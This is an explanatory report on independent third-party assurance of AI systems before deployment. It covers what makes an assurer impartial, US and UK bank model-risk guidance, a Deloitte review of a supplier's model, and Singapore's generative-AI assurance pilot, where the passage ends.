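# Independent third-party assurance of AI systems before deployment, and what makes it impartial

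## What third-party assurance is and what can bias an assurer

Third-party assurance of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of a claim about it, by a body that neither made the system nor uses it. The examiner compares the evidence with stated criteria and reports to people who will rely on the result, such as banks that buy credit models and employers that buy software for ranking job applicants. Accounting firms, consultancies, testing laboratories and non-profit groups do this work. Much of it happens before deployment, which is when an organisation puts a system into real use.

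Demand for third-party assurance exists because the maker of an AI system knows far more about it than a buyer does and has reasons to describe it favourably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot close this gap in knowledge alone, because many details that bear on safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An outside examiner can look at the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that third-party firms make up a relatively small share of the British market for all kinds of AI assurance, which it values at about £1 billion in 2024, with more than 520 companies.

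Third-party assurance is worth paying for only if the assurer's conclusions are based on the evidence. A biased report may leave a bank worse off than no report, because the bank stops looking for problems.

### One bank, one supplier, three kinds of assessment

Suppose a supplier sells a bank a model that scores loan applications. When the supplier's engineers test the model before the sale, that is first-party assessment, because the organisation that provides the model also assesses it. When the bank's risk staff then try the model on old loans, that is second-party assessment, because the bank has an interest in using it. A laboratory that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the model carries out third-party assessment. These definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for testing,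 inspection and certification.

An assessment by an outside consultant is not necessarily third-party, because the ISO/IEC definitions also depend on who controls the work. A consultant who tests the model on the supplier's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, and a consultant whom the bank controls is doing second-party work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a different department of the supplier might qualify.

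The labels also depend on what is being assessed. When the bank builds the supplier's model into its own lending system, and the soundness of that system is being assessed, the bank is the provider. Checks by its own staff, which banks call model validation, are then first-party from a borrower's standpoint.

According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, a firm that assesses itself (first-party assessment) benefits from access to the relevant material, and internal methods are currently more mature than external ones. But NTIA warns that firms may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

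### Five roles, and who may combine them

Accountants have defined the roles in assurance in more detail. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, so it can apply to AI. It names five roles. The responsible party answers for the subject being examined. The measurer or evaluator assesses that subject against the criteria. The engaging party hires the practitioner, who gathers evidence and issues a conclusion. The intended users rely on the practitioner's report.

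One company can fill several of these roles. Here are two ways to arrange an examination of the loan model:

| Role | The supplier commissions the report | The bank commissions the report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Supplier | Supplier |
| Measurer or evaluator | Supplier | Outside firm |
| Engaging party | Supplier | Bank |
| Practitioner | Outside firm | Outside firm |
| Intended users | Bank and other customers | Bank |

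When the supplier commissions the report, it measures its own model, publishes the result, and hires a firm to check it. Accountants call this an attestation engagement. The report the bank commissions in the table is a direct engagement, because the outside firm measures the model.

IAASB sets a few limits on these combinations. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party can be an intended user but not the only one, because assurance is meant to raise someone else's confidence. These limits allow the supplier to choose and pay the firm that examines it, an arrangement called the client-pays model. IAASB's standard describes it as common in attestation work for the responsible party to also be the measurer and engaging party.

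The practitioner's control over the work counterbalances the engaging party's influence. The engaging party may ask for particular tests, but the practitioner decides what procedures are needed to support the conclusion and must add more if those tests are not enough. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. A practitioner who relies on an outside expert, as an accounting firm examining a machine-learning model often would, remains fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's provisions on such experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

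Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the AI field should adopt this apparatus instead of inventing a new one. Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, so the argument is not disinterested. But the paper does identify a real weakness, the lack of criteria specific enough to check. An examiner can check a claim that a system "is fair" only if it is restated as something measurable, such as whether selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance. According to Brown, the firms that audited large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act handled questions about procedure well, but found hardly any ready criteria for how the algorithms should behave and had to develop their own.

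Whoever chooses the criteria for an assessment has considerable influence over the verdict before any testing begins, so the choice affects impartiality as well as rigour. For example, a loan model may fail if fairness is defined as equal approval rates but pass if it is defined as equal error rates, and both definitions are reasonable.

### How much assurance, and how it differs from advice

ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion that the supplier's account of the loan model's error rates is in line with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the account is materially wrong.

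A limited-assurance engagement on the loan model might consist of interviewing the developers, reading their test reports, and comparing quarterly error rates. For reasonable assurance, the firm would probably also rerun tests on a sample of applications, trace the data to its source, and test the controls meant to stop unauthorised changes to the model. A limited-assurance report has to warn readers that its level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The warning is needed because the IAASB lets limited assurance range from a little more than an inconsequential gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance.

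Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk, because practitioners test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Sampling is harder for AI because a model can give different outputs on different runs, and Brown concedes that the profession hasn't settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

Consulting differs from assurance. If the bank asks a consultant how to set the model's cut-off score, they agree the scope together, and the consultant recommends what to do and may help do it. The work is generally for the bank's benefit alone, and no outsider receives a conclusion to rely on. The IAASB treats any work that meets its definition of assurance as assurance, whatever the contract calls it, and tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" in other kinds of report where they would mislead. An assurance report may contain recommendations,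 but the practitioner has to keep them clearly separate from the conclusion.

### "Audit" and "assurance"

Writers on AI use "audit" and "assurance" in conflicting ways. Kim and colleagues tried out an assurance procedure on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They reserve "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and with a punitive purpose. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life, and aims at improvement. By contrast, Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that independence is central to some definitions of an audit, so a check by the product's own team might better be called "evaluation" or "assurance". Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" only for third-party work with deep access to non-public information. ISO/IEC's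 definition of an audit requires only that someone gather relevant information and judge objectively how far the object being audited meets requirements set in advance.

A buyer who hears that a system "passed an audit" therefore learns nothing certain about who examined it or how much they saw.

This report's terminology closely follows that of accountants and the UK government, which treats assurance as the broad field and auditing as one specialism within it. Assurance means examining a system or claim against stated criteria and reporting the findings to people who will rely on them. An audit is an assurance engagement that checks conformity with a law, a standard or a stated commitment. An evaluation tests what an AI system does or can do, and may form part of an audit. The assurer is the person or firm that carries out the assurance (the "practitioner" in ISAE 3000). Many of the sources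 use "audit" more loosely.

### Independence and impartiality

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment. An assurer is independent in the wider sense if it has no financial, ownership, past work or personal ties that could sway the result, and impartial if it judges on the evidence alone. An assurer with one of these qualities usually has the other, but not always.

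An assurer can be independent and still be biased. A non-profit laboratory might take no money from the supplier or the bank, but have a director who has campaigned for years against automated lending and reads every ambiguous result as proof of harm. Staff at another laboratory, equally free of ties, could be in a hurry and copy the supplier's test results into their report without rerunning them. This is strictly a failure of care and competence, but it biases the report towards the supplier, because the report relies on the supplier's account of whatever the staff did not check.

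Neither laboratory would break a conflict-of-interest rule. But the accounting profession's international code of ethics, which the professional body ACCA reproduces in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), lists several biases that can arise without a financial tie. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give extra weight to information that fits an existing belief. Anchoring is the tendency to base later judgments on the first piece of information received, which for an AI assurer is often the developer's own documentation. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it, which is an obvious risk for anyone who uses one AI model to grade another.

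In the opposite case, an accounting firm earns a fifth of its income from the supplier. It finds that the loan model rejects creditworthy older applicants unusually often, reports this on the first page, and loses the client. The report is impartial despite the financial tie. But when the same firm reports no problems, the bank cannot tell whether it found none or withheld them to keep the client.

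This is why accountants ask for independence in two senses. Independence of mind is the state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the assurer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. Rules on assurers deal mostly with ties such as fees, shareholdings and former jobs, because these leave a record and nobody can inspect a state of mind. Ties give users indirect evidence of impartiality, and the examples above show that this evidence can mislead in either direction.

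### Five threats to an assurer's judgment

The code sorts the dangers into five kinds. Its definitions are general; the AI examples below are illustrations.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could improperly influence judgment. For example, a testing firm may hope the supplier will hire it again next year. In AI, the interest may also be access to models. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside evaluators of the most capable models depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator with no fee at stake may therefore still fear losing early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues also cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Specialist AI assurers would find that kind of dependence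 hard to avoid because only a few companies build the most capable models.

Self-review means assessing work that one's own firm designed, advised on or carried out. For example, a consultancy might help a supplier design its bias tests and later rely on those tests when examining the supplier's controls. To report a flaw in the tests, it would have to criticize its own colleagues' work. The code covers earlier work by anyone in the firm, so sending a different team may reduce the threat but does not remove it.

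An assurer can also promote a client's position to the point where the assurer's objectivity suffers, which the code calls an advocacy threat. For example, if a firm testifies to a legislature on behalf of a hiring-software company and argues that the product treats applicants fairly, the firm will find it awkward to report the opposite six months later.

Familiarity biases an assurer more slowly, as a long or close relationship makes them too sympathetic to the client's interests or too accepting of its work. For example, an evaluator who has tested five versions of a chatbot with the same engineers, some of them former colleagues, might accept their plausible explanation for a strange result and skip an extra test. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

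Intimidation is actual or perceived pressure that deters the assurer from acting objectively. A developer might hint that it will replace the assurer, withdraw access to the model, or sue over a detailed description of a failure. If the assurer perceives such pressure, it counts as intimidation even without an explicit threat.

One arrangement can create several of these threats. A consultancy that designed the bias tests and wants next year's contract faces both self-review and self-interest threats. Under the code, an accountant who identifies a threat must ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would find the situation acceptable. If not, the accountant has to remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or turn down the work.

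These duties apply to accountants. Many AI assurers are engineers or researchers, who are bound by the accountants' code or a similar one only if a law, a contract or their own undertaking requires it. An assurer who claims to follow ISAE 3000 must comply with ethical requirements at least as demanding as the accountants' code and name those requirements in the report.

### What changes before deployment

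The best argument for examining a system early is that its developers can still change it in response to the findings. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Kim and colleagues say more generally that problems found early are usually easier and cheaper to fix.

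However, an assurer that reports a defect, suggests a remedy, and then judges the repaired system is partly reviewing its own advice. This self-review threat grows as the assessment comes closer to joint repair work.

The launch schedule also puts pressure on an assurer. By the last weeks before release, the client has announced a date, booked customers and spent most of the budget, so bad news does the most damage just when the assurer is most likely to deliver it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' own safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release can go ahead. An outside assurer is further from the chain of command but works to the same schedule. It also needs access to the system. Anyone can test a public product, but, as Diakopoulos notes, external auditors can work before deployment only if the developer invites them or the law requires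 it.

ISO/IEC separates verification, which confirms claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Before launch, an assurer can verify that the loan model reached a stated error rate on last year's applications. But it can only validate the claim that the model will treat next year's applicants well, because no borrower has yet repaid or defaulted on a loan that the model approved. The assurer has to infer from test results how the model will perform in use, and this gives a biased assurer more room to favor a conclusion than it would have with a year of outcomes to account for.

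Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assurance finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its surrounding software or its users' habits change. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. ISAE 3000 does not require the practitioner to carry out further procedures after the date of the report, so a clean report from before launch can stay in circulation long after the system has changed.

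### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Since nobody can observe impartiality directly, the practical course is to look at the arrangements around the assurer.

1. Who chooses the assurer? A company that picks its own examiner can shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard terms of engagement.

2. Who pays? The payer is often also the chooser, but the two can be separate: a regulator might appoint an assurer and send the bill to the company. A fee creates a stronger self-interest threat when the payer can also withhold the next contract.

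3. Who sets the scope? An assurer can examine the harmless half of a system with complete honesty and leave the reader no wiser about the rest. NTIA regards disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical, all the more so while the field lacks agreed standards.

4. What evidence is open to the assurer? Diakopoulos treats the ability to feed a model inputs and observe its outputs as the bare minimum. Some questions need the model's internal parameters, its training data or the company's records. Assurers have told the UK government that lack of information hampers their work, and clients' worries about commercial confidentiality are one reason for it.

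5. Who sees the report? If only the client reads it, the client can bury it. Full publication has drawbacks too: two industry associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, told NTIA that public disclosure of internal assessments can make them less thorough. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.

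6. Who can punish a bad assurer? An accountant can face a professional body's disciplinary procedures. AI assurance has no established profession to do the same. The UK government wants one, but in 2025 it judged that an immediate move to a regulated industry body might be premature, and it found that no organisation with accreditation from the national accreditation service, UKAS, was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. It planned a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. By September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on*, that consortium had a chair, the computing institute BCS.

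## Why banks hire outside reviewers, and a supplier's model reviewed by Deloitte

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what interest to charge and how much money to hold against losses. A bank can lose money if a model is wrong, or if its staff use a good model for the wrong job. Bank supervisors call this model risk. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rest on a model's output.

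Model risk comes from misuse as well as error, so a supplier's general test report cannot establish how much risk a model poses to a particular bank. Suppose a supplier's model scores applicants for car loans accurately, and a bank uses it to score small businesses. The model risk is high even though the model is sound. A reviewer therefore has to know how the bank plans to use a model as well as how the model works.

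How closely a bank should examine a model depends on what regulators call its materiality, which combines the model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A model that scores every mortgage applicant is highly material. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may only need to record that the model exists and watch for changes that would make it more material. The regulators also want banks to consider their models together, because models that share a data source can go wrong at the same time.

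### The three parts of validation

Validation is the bank's check that a model performs as expected, and it usually happens before first use. The regulators divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

A reviewer judges conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. For a loan model, the reviewer might ask why the supplier left out the applicant's existing debts, or whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's customers. Many machine-learning models, unlike an economist's model, have no theory to examine. The regulators accept that it may be more practical to check some models in other ways, such as comparing them with another model or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the output.

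Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A reviewer can run the loan model on old applications and count how many of the borrowers it rated as safe later defaulted. If the gap between predictions and outcomes exceeds the bank's threshold, the bank may need to adjust the model, recalibrate it (correct its outputs to match observed results) or build a new one.

Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks once the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change. A bank that finds its model drifting may apply an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output, until it has a better fix.

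Before deployment, outcomes analysis has to rely on past cases, and monitoring is only a plan. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, the regulators suggest that it limit the model's use or monitor its performance more closely.

### What US supervisors have asked for since April 2026

From 2011, large US banks used guidance known as SR 11-7, its number among the Federal Reserve's supervisory letters. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

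SR 26-2 keeps the central idea of the old guidance, effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to make others act on their findings.

An outside reviewer can bring expertise and separation from the developers, but usually lacks authority inside the bank. A consultant cannot stop a product launch, and the head of lending can ignore a report that nobody more senior receives. An outside review counts as effective challenge only if a risk committee, or someone else with power inside the bank, receives the findings and acts on them.

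The agencies now write much less about independence. The 2011 guidance discussed it at length, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explained in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It included ways to protect independence, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it was. In that guidance, the agencies also told banks to review each model at least once a year. In SR 26-2, they ask only for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and set no timetable for reviews.

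They add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is reasonable, since a rigorous reviewer who sits near the developers may find more than a separate validation department that approves everything. But a bank that relaxes the structure loses a crude safeguard that is easy to check. A board or an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending, whereas to judge rigour they have to read and understand the validators' work.

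For models that banks buy, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call validation an important part of risk management and accept that either internal or outside parties may do it. They consider it sound practice to understand the supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance, and then monitor its results. The 2011 guidance was more demanding. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, it called for banks to obtain evidence from suppliers about how they developed a model, and to keep contingency plans in case a supplier failed them. The new guidance does not explicitly call for such plans.

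The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. A US bank that hires an outside validator today is probably less motivated by fear of its examiner than it would have been in 2015.

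### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and machine-learning models of the kind that score loans. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers therefore has to rely on its general risk management. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many concerns for themselves, especially about agentic AI.

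In April the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express reported in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* that regulators were already questioning banks privately, to learn how they use the technology rather than to prescribe anything. But the request does not appear in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December.

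The list does include a framework for the OCC's own examiners, dated 4 November 2026. Its title uses "Super Intelligence", the term that the OCC, citing an executive order, now uses for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation" and tighter limits on what the system may do alone. It gives consequences more weight than technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it does not count as a model.

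The framework gives examiners questions to ask. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. The OCC lets the appropriate degree of independence for testers depend on the case, so a bank could cite the framework equally well to support hiring an outside tester for a payments agent or using its own staff.

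### Independent validation in Britain

British supervisors give independence more prominence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The fourth is "Independent model validation". *SS1/23* applies to models that inform business decisions, whether a bank built or bought them, and "regardless of technology", so it has no exclusion like the American one for generative AI. One of its supporting principles covers the risks of AI in modelling.

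CIMCON, a software seller, summarizes the fourth principle in *PRA issues supervisory statement SS1/23 model risk management principles for banks*. A bank needs an independent validation process that reviews models and later revalidates them, verifies that the processes around them work, and monitors their performance. The bank can use its own employees as validators, provided that they are separate from the people whose work they check.

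The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) confined the statement to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, although the PRA had consulted on a version for all the banks it regulates. In April 2026, the PRA amended the statement as part of a batch of changes that it classed as low-impact. Under its *LIAF01/26* (2026), banks with that permission must now also assess against SS1/23 how they manage the models in their stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn.

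Suppliers' secrecy causes the same difficulty in Britain as in the United States. According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, the PRA accepts that a supplier's documentation will leave out proprietary details, but expects the bank to obtain enough information to validate its own use of the model. A British bank can cite this expectation in negotiations if a supplier refuses to provide that information.

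### Four reasons to go outside

Few banks publish their reasons for hiring a reviewer. Most of the evidence comes from supervisors, who describe the difficulties banks face and the help they may use. This evidence supports some of the usual explanations better than others.

The best-documented reason banks hire outside reviewers is a shortage of in-house skills. The 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies, says that a bank may engage outside support to supplement its own staff's expertise. A small bank may have nobody who can analyze a machine-learning model, and even a large one may not want to employ a specialist for a single purchase.

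Supervisors also acknowledge, in SR 26-2, that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys. In September 2026, US regulators complained that core providers, the companies that supply banks' central processing systems, sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

It is reasonable to infer that banks hire outsiders to get around this. Under a confidentiality agreement, a supplier may let an accounting firm inspect material that it would not give to a customer that might build a rival model. But the supplier can also refuse the accounting firm. When information is missing, the 2023 guidance suggests that a bank record the gap, look for other evidence, add controls or choose another supplier. An outside reviewer may help look for evidence but cannot force anyone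 to disclose it.

Separation from the developers is a documented aim of validation, and in SR 26-2 the agencies warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and the groups that validate them. The idea that banks hire outsiders for this reason is again an inference. When a bank buys a model, its own validators are already separate from the supplier's engineers, but they might be swayed by colleagues in the sales or lending department who chose the product and want to launch it. An outside reviewer has no boss in that department, although the department may still control the reviewer's fee.

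A bank may also want evidence to show its board and its supervisors. The Deloitte case is a documented example involving a risk committee. Wanting evidence for supervisors is a plausible motive, but it is inferred. The US agencies' promise not to criticise banks for departing from SR 26-2 has weakened that motive since April 2026.

### The bank stays responsible

In the 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that using outside parties does not diminish a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. They apply the same rule when a bank hires outside reviewers to help examine a supplier. The bank should consider whether the reviewers are capable, whether their findings fit its own plans for the product, and what it risks by relying on them. For example, a bank that plans to use a model for credit cards cannot simply adopt a reviewer's approval of that model for prime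 mortgages.

Supervisors use the term "third party" for any outside business that a bank deals with. Both the supplier of a model and the consultant who reviews it are third parties in this sense. In principle, then, a bank should investigate its reviewer, including the reviewer's other clients, as it would any other supplier.

The US agencies have proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with a less detailed version. The public has until 16 December 2026 to comment, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies would also explicitly acknowledge that banks can consider the results of work by consultants,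 auditors and law firms.

Another passage in the proposal could weaken checks on reviewers. The agencies say that a bank may choose not to keep extensive inventories of relationships that pose limited risk, and they give auditing and legal advice as examples. That is sensible for a routine audit of office expenses, but if a bank also classifies its AI reviewer as limited risk, it may never ask what other work the reviewer does for the supplier.

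### What Deloitte did

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has described one such review in *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models*, a short, undated case study on the UK government's website. The client, an unnamed financial company that may or may not be a bank, was considering a partnership with a service provider that had developed and deployed a machine-learning model for predictive analytics. The two companies planned to develop financial products and market them to the client's customers. The client's risk committee wanted some reassurance about the model before approving the business side's request to go ahead.

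Deloitte examined the model's data (including its sources and quality), how the provider built the model, and how the provider ran it and produced outputs. It considered how robust the development process was and whether the provider could explain outputs in terms of inputs. The review did not cover the provider's related risk assessments. Deloitte used procedures it had developed, and the client drew on Deloitte's expertise to help define them. The client used the findings in its process for approving new products.

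The supplier gave Deloitte access to all its documentation and assigned someone to explain its processes and controls, but it had not documented them well. Its staff did not understand the type, amount or quality of documentation that an AI assurance engagement needs. A confidentiality agreement would not have solved this problem, because the supplier was already sharing what it had. When documentation is inadequate, a reviewer has to depend more on what the supplier's staff say in interviews.

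Deloitte did not issue a formal assurance opinion because, it explains, the client did not require one and the provider had no regulatory requirements to meet. The agreed format was "Review and Recommend", in which Deloitte checked the chosen aspects and made recommendations. Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance, the poor documentation would have required a practitioner to find other evidence, qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. In a review-and-recommend engagement, the reviewer can instead list the same weakness as something to improve.

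The format also limits who can use the result. The committee could weigh Deloitte's findings because it knew what it had asked for. A second bank that heard Deloitte had "reviewed" the model would not learn whether the model met any standard, since Deloitte gave no opinion that it did.

The arrangement had three strengths that made an unwelcome finding easier to report. The buyer commissioned the work, so Deloitte did not depend on the supplier for this fee. The buyer's request came from the committee whose job was to question the deal, and the review came before the decision.

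It is less clear whether the review counts as third-party assessment. Deloitte calls its work an independent assessment, and it was evidently separate from the provider's development team. But under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant whom the buyer controls does second-party work, and the case study does not make clear who had final control over the scope. Deloitte also does not say whether it sold other services to the client or the provider, what it recommended, or whether the committee approved the partnership. Because this is a single case that Deloitte wrote up itself, it can illustrate how such reviews proceed but is weak evidence of how well they work.

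### A bought model that predicts too few defaults

Deloitte's three areas do not include comparing the model's predictions with outcomes among the client's own customers. For a credit model this would be a serious omission, because a supplier can follow a careful process and still produce a model that fails on another company's borrowers.

A bank wants to buy a model that scores applications for personal loans, but the supplier will not release the code. The bank gives a reviewer the records of 5,000 past loans whose outcomes it already knows. The supplier did not use these records to build the model, so they can serve as holdout data. The reviewer runs the original applications through the model and adds up its predictions. The model predicts that 200 of the borrowers (4%) will default, but 300 (6%) actually did.

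Chance is a poor explanation for the 100 defaults above the prediction. If each of the 5,000 borrowers had a 4% probability of default and the outcomes were independent, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 14, so the excess is roughly seven standard deviations. But the outcomes are not fully independent, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once, and a bad year could still explain the excess. The reviewer would have to check the dates of the loans.

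The error is large enough to reverse the bank's decision. Suppose each loan is for $10,000, the bank earns an average of $300 per loan before default losses, and it loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults. If 4% of borrowers default, losses average $240 per loan and the bank makes $60 per loan. If 6% default, losses average $360 and the bank loses $60 per loan. Over 5,000 loans, the bank would lose $300,000 instead of making the $300,000 it expected.

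The reviewer's next job is to find out where the extra 100 defaults come from. Here are two possible patterns:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults, if the error is even | Actual defaults, if one group causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 4,000 | 150 | 225 | 150 |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

If the model underestimates both groups' default rates by the same proportion, the bank can raise every prediction by half and may still find the model useful. If the self-employed account for the whole error, they default at 15% when the model predicts 5%. Raising every prediction by half would bring theirs to only 7.5% and overstate the risk of everyone else. The bank would do better not to use the model for self-employed applicants until the supplier has rebuilt it.

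The supplier may object that the comparison is unfair, perhaps because its model predicts defaults within one year, whereas the bank counted defaults over the whole life of each loan. The reviewer should have caught such a mismatch before running the test. No reviewer, however, can learn much from the bank's data about applicants its old system turned away, because the bank has outcomes only for people it accepted.

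Bias can easily affect these judgments. A reviewer who wants to please the product team can accept the "bad year" explanation without checking the dates, and one who hopes to sell the bank a replacement can condemn a model that needs only recalibration. The bank can limit this bias by setting its threshold before the test. If it has already decided that a gap of more than one percentage point is a failure, the reviewer has to report any larger gap as a failure before discussing the reasons for it.

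### Firms that sell both models and validation

Many consultancies that validate models also help banks build them. McKinsey, for example, advises banks on their models and has a validation business, Risk Dynamics. People who have built credit models know where builders take shortcuts, which helps them review other models. A bank that excluded every firm with that experience would have few competent reviewers left.

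The clearest case of self-review is a firm that builds a model for a bank and then validates it, even if the validators come from another office or a subsidiary.

Less obvious cases arise from smaller pieces of work. A consultancy may write the bank's standard for testing models and later use it to validate one. Or it may have cleaned the data the supplier used to train the model. In the invented example, the reviewer might find that the model predicts too few defaults, recommend raising every prediction by half, and return a month later to check the change it recommended.

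A firm that builds models for other banks may have an interest in the result of a review even if it had no part in building the model under review. It has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to win the supplier as a client, and a reason to be harsh if it sells a competing model. A bank that looks only for leniency could accept an unfairly harsh review and pay to replace a model that worked.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies tell banks to oversee outside help properly and define roles clearly, but they do not forbid one firm from both building and validating a model. The bank therefore has to set limits in its contract with the reviewer. It can require the reviewer to disclose its work for the supplier and for the bank's own lending department, and bar it from bidding to repair the model. It can also have someone else make the final check of any repair, and have the reviewer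 report to the risk committee rather than to the department that wants the product. These terms cost money and exclude some capable firms. But regulators have sanctioned consultants over their independence in other work for banks, so a bank has reason not to take a reviewer's assurances on trust.

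## Trials that pair financial firms with outside testers

A bank that picks and pays its own reviewer has to write its own safeguards into the contract. A public body can take over part of that work by finding the tester, setting the rules or paying for the testing. In Singapore, a foundation that belongs to a government agency matched companies with testing firms. In Britain, a regulator hired one testing firm to work with banks and other companies the regulator had selected.

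### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test generative AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, most AI testing had focused on the safety of general-purpose models. But a company that builds an application on such a model connects it to its own data and processes, and each connection adds another possible point of failure.

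The AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. IMDA listed finance among the ten industries that took part, in a press release that DIGITIMES carried. Each of the other nine industries must have supplied at least one organisation, so at most eight of the 17 came from finance.

The foundation set five rules. The application had to use at least one large language model (the kind behind chatbots) or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or intended to go live, so some tests could come after deployment. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model, and run technical tests instead of checking whether the company had followed a process. Finally, the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the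 application.

That last rule ensures only limited independence. A consultancy that had advised the company on the application's design would satisfy it, as would a testing firm in which the company held shares. None of the five rules covers who pays the tester or stops a company from rejecting a tester it dislikes.

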